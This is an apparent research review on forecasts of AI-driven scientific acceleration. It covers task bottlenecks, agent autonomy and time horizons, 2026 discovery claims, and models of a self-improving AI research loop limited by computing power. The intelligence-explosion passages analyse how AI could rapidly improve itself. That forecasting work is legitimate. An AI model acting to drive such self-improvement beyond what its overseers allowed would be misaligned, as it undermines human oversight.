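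The model also measures progress per dollar, which can differ greatly from progress per year. Suppose a two-year project includes keeping mice for a year, which accounts for only 5% of its cost, and AI makes everything else instant and free. The model would limit progress per dollar to 400 times its original rate, but the project would still take a year, so it would finish only twice as fast.

The two results are compatible because a laboratory can run many projects at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which dates from 1988 and is about using extra processors to solve a larger problem rather than the same problem faster. A field that started hundreds of mouse projects together would wait a year for the first results, but could then produce hundreds of times as many results per year as before.

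Published speedups often combine the gain from faster experiments with the gain from running more of them at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in eight days. They count this as a speedup of about 40 times, because each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand. If the system ran day and night in full batches of 16, each batch took about four and a half hours. That is less than three times faster than a half-day of 12 hours, and the rest of the speedup came from running 16 experiments at once.

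Parallel work does little to speed up a series of experiments that build on each other, which is why Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. The number of discoveries per year could therefore rise tenfold while a particular treatment arrives only a little sooner.

Broad outcomes such as lifespan or economic growth face bottlenecks across fields as well as within them, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Someone saved from heart disease can still die of cancer or dementia, so rapid progress against one disease adds less to lifespan than it might seem. Similarly, the slowest-improving sectors limit overall economic growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links, which delays the large gains. That is a stricter condition than Benjamin Jones's for a tenfold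 speedup in one field, which is automating roughly half of human tasks.

### What autonomy adds and what coverage adds

Some of the bottlenecks in research exist because AI isn't fully autonomous. Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices (a routine step in statistics) very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. People also have to check the results. In his talk, Benjamin Jones observed that 98% is an excellent score on a test, but in research the other 2% can ruin the project. If a project has 50 steps, AI gets each one right 98% of the time and any error is fatal, the project succeeds only about 36% of the time. Until AI can catch its own mistakes, people have to look for them, and that work stays in f.

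We can use the 1/f² rule to separate this effect from the effect of physical work. Suppose that in both invented fields, 10% of spending goes to people who choose the next step and check results. Hands-on work and equipment again take 50% in the laboratory field and 5% in the computational one, and AI does everything else perfectly. In the table, autonomous AI also takes over the choosing and checking, and better robots replace half of the physical spending.

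| What AI and machines do | Limit in the laboratory field | Limit in the computational field |
|---|---|---|
| Other thinking tasks only | 2.8 times | 44 times |
| Other thinking tasks, with autonomy | 4 times | 400 times |
| Other thinking tasks, with better robots | 8 times | 64 times |
| Other thinking tasks, with autonomy and better robots | 16 times | 1,600 times |

In the computational field, autonomy raises the limit ninefold and better robots add much less. In the laboratory field, autonomy raises it by less than half, while better robots nearly triple it. Autonomy's effect depends on the assumption that choosing and checking take 10% of spending. If they took 30% in the laboratory field, the starting limit would fall to about 1.6. Autonomy would then raise it by a factor of about 2.6, but only to 4, because half of spending would still go to physical work that had not improved.

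Two forecasters who disagreed about software or mathematics could therefore settle much of their disagreement by agreeing on when AI will be autonomous, but this would settle less in laboratory biology. With these numbers, autonomous AI raises the field's pace from 2.8 times to 4 times its present level. To reach Amodei's tenfold figure, machines would also have to take over a little more than a third of the physical work, or make it much more productive in some other way.

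People who forecast fast progress have reasons to expect the bottlenecks to ease. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a related model and data on past automation to estimate how weak links will limit AI's effect on growth. In that model, new ideas improve all tasks in a general way. Coey (2026) criticises this in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, because he expects strong incentives to aim innovation at the bottlenecks. He also suggests that better machines may make people more productive at the tasks they still perform. If AI guidance doubled the productivity of all the remaining work in the laboratory field, for instance, the limit would rise from 4 to 8 without any new robots. Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

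*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones's model takes the rate of that spread as given. His formula can be used to calculate what happens once machines can do a certain share of research, but not whether autonomous AI would need two years or twenty to build machines that can do the rest.

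Some fast forecasters also think the disagreement is about how much of the work AI will be able to do. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers. Bayesian Investor thinks they disagree about how much weak links will constrain growth, probably because they disagree about how wide a range of tasks AI will handle. Doing research autonomously is only part of that range.

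## Can AI become an autonomous researcher without slow experience in the world?

Benjamin Jones's formula takes the share of research that machines can do as given, so a forecaster can take a date for autonomous AI from another source. Narayanan and Kapoor think that date itself depends on the outside world, because AI will become reliable enough to work alone only by practising on real tasks in real organisations, which is slow. If they are right, the outside world would both delay autonomous AI and slow the research it does once it exists. That would also undermine the crux test, because two forecasters could hardly agree on when AI will be autonomous unless they already agreed on how much the world slows it down. But if AI can learn to do research on an AI company's own computers, autonomy could come early, while laboratories and clinical trials stayed as slow as they are now.

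### Narayanan's speed limit

Narayanan explained his argument to Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). An AI agent that books travel will keep running into situations its developers did not foresee. The developers can write a rule for each one, or the agent can learn from its failures. Narayanan doesn't expect developers to need such rules forever, but he thinks much of the learning has to happen "within real organizations doing real tasks". That takes time, because the failures have to happen first, and few customers want them to happen on their own trips.

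He gives the consequences of errors as much weight as the supply of data. In his experience, tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, are more useful than shopping agents. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a bad purchase costs money. Research includes both kinds of task. A poor hypothesis wastes a few minutes of a scientist's time, while a badly designed animal study can waste a year.

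Narayanan uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably. He recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-4, people expected useful agents almost at once because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. The AI as Normal Technology guide adds that OpenAI engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit its products to their work. That is good evidence that firms need help with today's AI, but weaker evidence that AI could not become reliable in some other way.

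The argument also fits AI research less well than it fits travel or farming. An AI company is a real organisation doing research, and its staff can correct an agent all day. The practice that Narayanan considers necessary is already available there, and an error usually wastes only some computing time.

### Transfer and sample efficiency

Cotra questions whether AI has to practise each job in the workplace. AI companies can train a model on code, games, simulations and their own internal work, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, and the skills might transfer to messier work. She suspects that AI is unreliable because it is still worse than people at one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. A model that acquired these abilities in one setting could use them in any other, so its developers would not have to collect millions of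 failures from every profession.

Cotra's reply depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example. She suggests that after ten million rounds of practice on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. A company that could collect 1,000 such examples a day would need about 27 years to collect ten million, but only ten days to collect 10,000. Narayanan's speed limit is therefore a major constraint only if AI learns little from each example.

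The outlook is worse for research, where each attempt takes a long time to produce a result. If a project takes six months to show whether its idea was any good, and a company runs 1,000 projects at once, collecting even 10,000 results takes five years. Human scientists learn their trade from far fewer projects. An AI system that learned as efficiently would largely avoid this delay, but one that needed Cotra's 10,000 examples would not, at least in a field with slow experiments.

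The answer depends heavily on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often immediately. AI systems have made progress on decades-old problems in these fields by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, so an AI scientist would have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

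Both camps in the Asterisk article thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet neither would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* team expects developers to fix such reliability problems plausibly within five years and probably within ten, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

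### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of progress toward autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a set of software and research tasks, gave AI systems the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

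These figures become hard to trust as the horizon grows. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Once a model succeeds at most of those, few harder tasks remain to show where it starts to fail, so its measured horizon depends on a handful of results. The task lengths are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

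A model that fails half the time cannot work unsupervised, so the horizon at 80% success is a better measure of autonomy than the horizon at 50%. The figures below come from METR's data, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
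| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon grew by only about 40%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 27 minutes to almost three hours.

If a model made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is about ten times, so task length alone does not explain the failures. Either the model recovers from some of its errors on long tasks, as Cotra hopes, or it fails some short tasks for other reasons. In the second case, people who cannot tell in advance which short tasks it will fail have to check all of its work.

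Time horizons also offer a rough test of transfer, and skill at coding evidently did not carry over to seeing and acting. METR's original tasks were mostly software and research. When METR (2026) applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

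Later models may be better at this. In an announcement quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically for robotics. This is the kind of transfer Cotra had in mind, but the claim comes from the company that sells the model, and training on similar tasks might explain part of the improvement. Cotra noted that outsiders cannot test transfer properly without knowing what a model was trained on.

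### Judgement is harder to train

In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tests, which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

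The way companies train these models helps explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. For code and mathematics, a program can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded. No program can do this for the choice of a research direction, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. So Narayanan's speed limit may apply more to a model's judgment about which research is worth doing than to its ability to handle messy real-world conditions.

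Evidence from real workplaces also suggests that AI is less autonomous than its time horizons imply. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predict. But researchers choose what to delegate, and if they hand over messier work as agents improve, his comparison will understate the agents' progress.

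### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the most detailed of these internal figures. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well its researchers' agents performed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might have been a small correction or a rescue, so the figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without one. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which are probably more common in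 open-ended research.

By OpenAI's account, its system was doing more and more of the research work in September 2026, but people still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, though people also use few words to plan. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's measurements are compatible with a substantial acceleration of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR put the acceleration at roughly twofold for Anthropic.

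### A whole research project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent gets a research question and no further help with the science. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data has learned to expect. The researchers who had spent months on each question graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

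Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, a computer and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. In an earlier test, described in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the same group asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store, and Kirgis and colleagues say it did so autonomously.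 These results count against the idea that agents need years of practice in each setting before they can deal with its practical problems.

The research itself was poor. The original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ones. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One agent had planned to spend around 40 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other rejected all six approaches it tried within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper claiming that what it had failed to find could not exist. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

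AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but they never started over with a new approach.

A reliable AI reviewer could ease the speed limit by replacing slow human feedback. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, a company could use the reviewer's scores for reinforcement learning and train better judgement without waiting for real-world results. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both of the papers their AI reviewers assessed were bad, so they cannot tell whether the reviewers had good taste or would have rejected any paper. In METR's tests, models failed to match people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to doubt that AI reviewers would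 be reliable.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They might also have favoured their own approach to the question. The team, which included Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design and interpretation. The team reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software for running agents and saw most of the same failures, except that the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores describe AI as of mid-2026, although METR's November tests found a similar weakness in judgement.

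### Who made the discoveries of 2026?

Both camps in the Asterisk article expected that in early 2029, AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". By the end of 2026, AI companies had announced several results that seem to contradict this. A discovery requires choosing the question, doing the work and checking the answer, so whether the results contradict the forecast depends on which of these steps AI must do alone to count as working "independently".

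Mathematics provides the strongest examples. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026) credits OpenAI with solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, and then publishing solutions to more than 300 open questions in one day. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, software that checks every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that AI systems at Google DeepMind independently solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years.

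If independence means doing the work without help, the 2025 expectation has already failed in mathematics, more than two years early. If it also includes deciding which questions are worth answering, these results do not refute the expectation, because people had already posed the problems. The announcements also reveal little about reliability, which depends on how many questions the model tried. Solving 300 out of 400 would show much greater reliability than solving 300 out of 40,000.

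Even in theoretical work, claims are harder to settle when software can't check the answer. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper on quantum gravity written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems introduced by the AI and that Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt".

The clearest dispute over credit came from biology. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, a novel enzyme system (MIT Technology Review, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, 2026). But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If that is right, the enzyme system could still be real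 and useful, but people had found the question and supplied part of the answer.

AI had more say over the research question in a chemistry project that Inc. Russia described in December 2026. Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one asked their AI systems to choose a promising direction. The systems proposed a new way to join carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule, and planned 384 experiments in half an hour. A robotic laboratory ran them, but most of the reactions did not give the desired result. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI adjust the conditions. The project took 31 days and produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

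An AI scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden plays a similar role in yeast research. It raises questions, proposes experiments and refines its knowledge from the results, but Origo's *Már a laborban is terjeszkedik az MI* (2026) notes that people still set the priorities and interpret the wider significance. Outside the sciences, the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. Inc. Russia reports that the model named a French viscount after 22 minutes, partly thanks to a footnote in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries then ordered the documents and found a diary entry in which the viscount described making one of the drawings.

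| Project | Who chose the question | Who did the work | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | Paul Erdős | AI | Lean |
| Carbon-bond chemistry | AI, at the scientists' request | AI and robots, with corrections from chemists | Experiments and chemists |
| Yeast research | AI, within priorities set by people | AI and automated equipment | AI, with people judging the significance |
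| 1808 sketchbook | A historian | AI | The historian, using archives |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | The original authors | AI | The original authors, who rejected both papers |

AI did most of the work in all five projects, but people chose the question, or at least the field. People also judged what the result was worth, except in mathematics. None of the projects meets the full definition of research autonomy, although the chemistry project came close until the reactions failed.

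Narayanan and Cotra would both expect AI to succeed first in mathematics, where it can practise endlessly and learn at once whether it was right, so OpenAI's results there favour neither view. Sound judgement in a field where answers take months would support Cotra's view, but AI showed little of it in the 2026 tests. In laboratory biology, autonomy and the outside limits may therefore be partly the same question, because the slow experiments that delay discoveries also delay the AI's training. The two are easier to separate in AI research, where many experiments take hours or days and the company that wants the results also owns the computers.

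## Is AI research limited by researchers or by computing power?

If forecasters agreed about autonomy, that should settle more of their disagreement about AI research than about any other field, because an AI system that could do all the thinking could also run the experiments. But experiments need computing power, and each company has a limited amount. If a million AI systems doing research had to share the machines that a few thousand people use today, most of their ideas might go untested.

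### How AI could speed up its own development

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI R&D. They hold the hardware fixed to find out what better software could achieve alone. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. When the AI systems find an improvement, each of them becomes more capable or needs less computing power to run. The same chips can then run better AI researchers or more of them, and these find the next improvement sooner unless it is much harder to find.

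Their simplest example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, because the easiest improvements have already been made, and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

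Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The time per doubling falls from two months to one and a half, then to just over one, and mathematically, progress becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, progress would slow before then, because there is a physical limit to how good an algorithm a fixed set of chips can run.

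The outcome depends on what Eth and Davidson call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the two examples, r settles at about 0.6 and 1.7.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might be roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today from software and hardware combined. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

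### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. Eth and Davidson rely on Epoch AI's analysis, which gives a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raise their own guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some improvements, such as those that give AI new abilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

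Computing power was also growing during this period. More computing power allows more experiments, so the estimates may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers. Each increase in hardware scale may also have made new, easy improvements possible, and these would stop appearing if the hardware stayed the same. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that spans the threshold. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene.

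Training a new model also takes time, often several months. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run is three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. They cite an estimate by Davidson that training could as much as triple the time between full automation and superhuman AI, which would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

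In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of total progress, which normally comes partly from growing hardware. If algorithms account for half of that progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, ten years of it would require about 20 years of algorithmic progress. Even forecasters who take the loop seriously therefore think it unlikely that AI would advance at ten times its recent pace for a whole year.

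### The case that computing power would stop the loop

Erdil and Barnett accept much of this argument. Their Epoch AI article says that a runaway loop would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But they think progress also needs data from experiments, which thinking can only partly replace. Among the kinds of software they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each by a factor of about three to four a year. They acknowledge that this match does not show how far extra researchers could have replaced the extra computing power.

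Like Jones, they argue from past automation. Code libraries, and more recently language models, have taken over much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress, though this is weaker evidence about automating all the thinking.

Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments in AI. They use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing as an example. At that elasticity, they argue, the loop would slow to a stop before software efficiency had improved tenfold. The company would then need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if the semiconductor industry and its suppliers used it widely.

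A simple model in which researchers and computing power matter equally at the start gives a similar answer. At that point, 1% more researchers adds only 0.5% to total research effort, so progress accelerates only if r, measured for both inputs together, is above 2. As AI researchers multiply and the computing power for experiments stays the same, each extra researcher adds less, and the r needed for acceleration rises. With an elasticity of 0.7, it reaches about 3.7 by the time there are ten times as many researchers. That is close to the top of Eth and Davidson's range before they allowed for fixed hardware, so Erdil and Barnett's conclusion follows for almost any value in the range.

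The elasticity also limits how fast research could go with infinitely many AI researchers. Using the same model, the table shows how far efficiency could improve before progress stopped accelerating, even if r were as high as 4.

| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Highest possible pace of software progress | Improvement in efficiency before acceleration ends, if r is 4 |
|---|---|---|
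| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 3 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 13 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | About 240 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times | About 1,500 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The maximum pace is lower than in Jones's model because the company cannot use the money it saves on researchers to buy more chips. Two forecasters who assumed fully autonomous AI researchers could still disagree about whether AI research would run at five times its present pace or a hundred. To settle that, they would need to know the elasticity for AI research itself.

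### One set of data, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the amount of computing power used for research. They then measured how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to people.

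Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power replace each other easily. Chips became much cheaper over the period, and the companies bought so many more that wages fell as a share of spending. When an input becomes cheaper and its share of spending rises, companies are substituting it for the other input.

The second model accounts for the growth of the best AI models. If a company needs experiments close to that size, its research depends on how many it can afford. AI models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. Companies still moved their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra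 researchers would add nothing unless they also had more experiments to run.

Neither estimate is reliable. The staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees, and some wages come from job advertisements. The main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company's research computing power in each year. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs in the second model, constant. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but in their model an elasticity below 1 would stop the loop, unless human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

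Later work has not settled the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much researcher time and computing power teams get, then compare what the teams achieve. Because this would be expensive, they also propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, likewise argue that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models when AI labour can replace human labour in AI research, but does not consider whether a shortage of computing power for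 training or experiments could stop the self-improvement loop.

### Better and smaller experiments

Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research because researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With almost unlimited time to think, automated researchers could also find bugs before starting a run, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result was clear.

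Better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps less if useful experiments have to be almost as large as the best models, which keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of experiments this large that the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If these experiments were essential, progress on algorithms should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

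However, Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that many algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, an improvement would be useful only once a company had enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, AI researchers could keep making discoveries while their models barely improved.

Davidson also objects that the manufacturing estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites Lifland and Kokotajlo's survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That would be a large effect within the range of human ability, but the estimate is based on only eight people's guesses.

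He thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. Here he infers the elasticity from a judgement about how fast research could go, so this part of his argument isn't independent support for a fast forecast. He sees a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would produce the equivalent of at least 100,000 times as much training computing power within a year.

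In an online discussion, a critic of the compute argument noted that computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times in 13 years, while the research workforce had grown perhaps a few thousand times. The critic argued that if the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. Davidson found this persuasive against the simplest model, but less so if the relevant input was the number of frontier-sized experiments, which had changed much less. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ in the same assumption. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how small an experiment can be and still show what will work in the largest models.

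AI systems that do research would also have to choose their experiments well, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' AI research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test chose their experiments badly, which saved computing power but made the research worse.

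### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether advances in AI were already speeding up further AI progress. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In their data, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort, including computing power, also roughly tripled. Doubling research effort therefore roughly doubles efficiency, which by their estimates adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort again, which means each point would have to increase it by about 15%.

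They estimate that each point has added about 9% to productivity since coding agents launched. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

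The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. By the same arithmetic, that is only 2% to 4% per point. Gains in staff productivity also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as people. But an average over more than a year would not show a recent increase. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

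These estimates are for research that people still direct, so they don't measure what fully autonomous researchers would achieve. They also leave out economic feedback, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If the capacity available for experiments grew as fast, a fivefold limit on research effort would rise to about sixteenfold after a year. But some of this growth is already needed to maintain the present pace of progress, because improvements become harder to find.

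An acceleration could also end early or stay within a narrow range of tasks. AI may be best at improving parts of the process where a computer can quickly check the result, such as the code that makes chips run efficiently. If that code is already half as efficient as it could be, perfecting it would only double its efficiency. Other parts of the process would then limit further progress. The paper also distinguishes the abilities that help optimise algorithms from the broader abilities useful in the wider economy. If only the first kind improved faster, the rest of science might speed up much less than progress in algorithms.

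### What the companies reported

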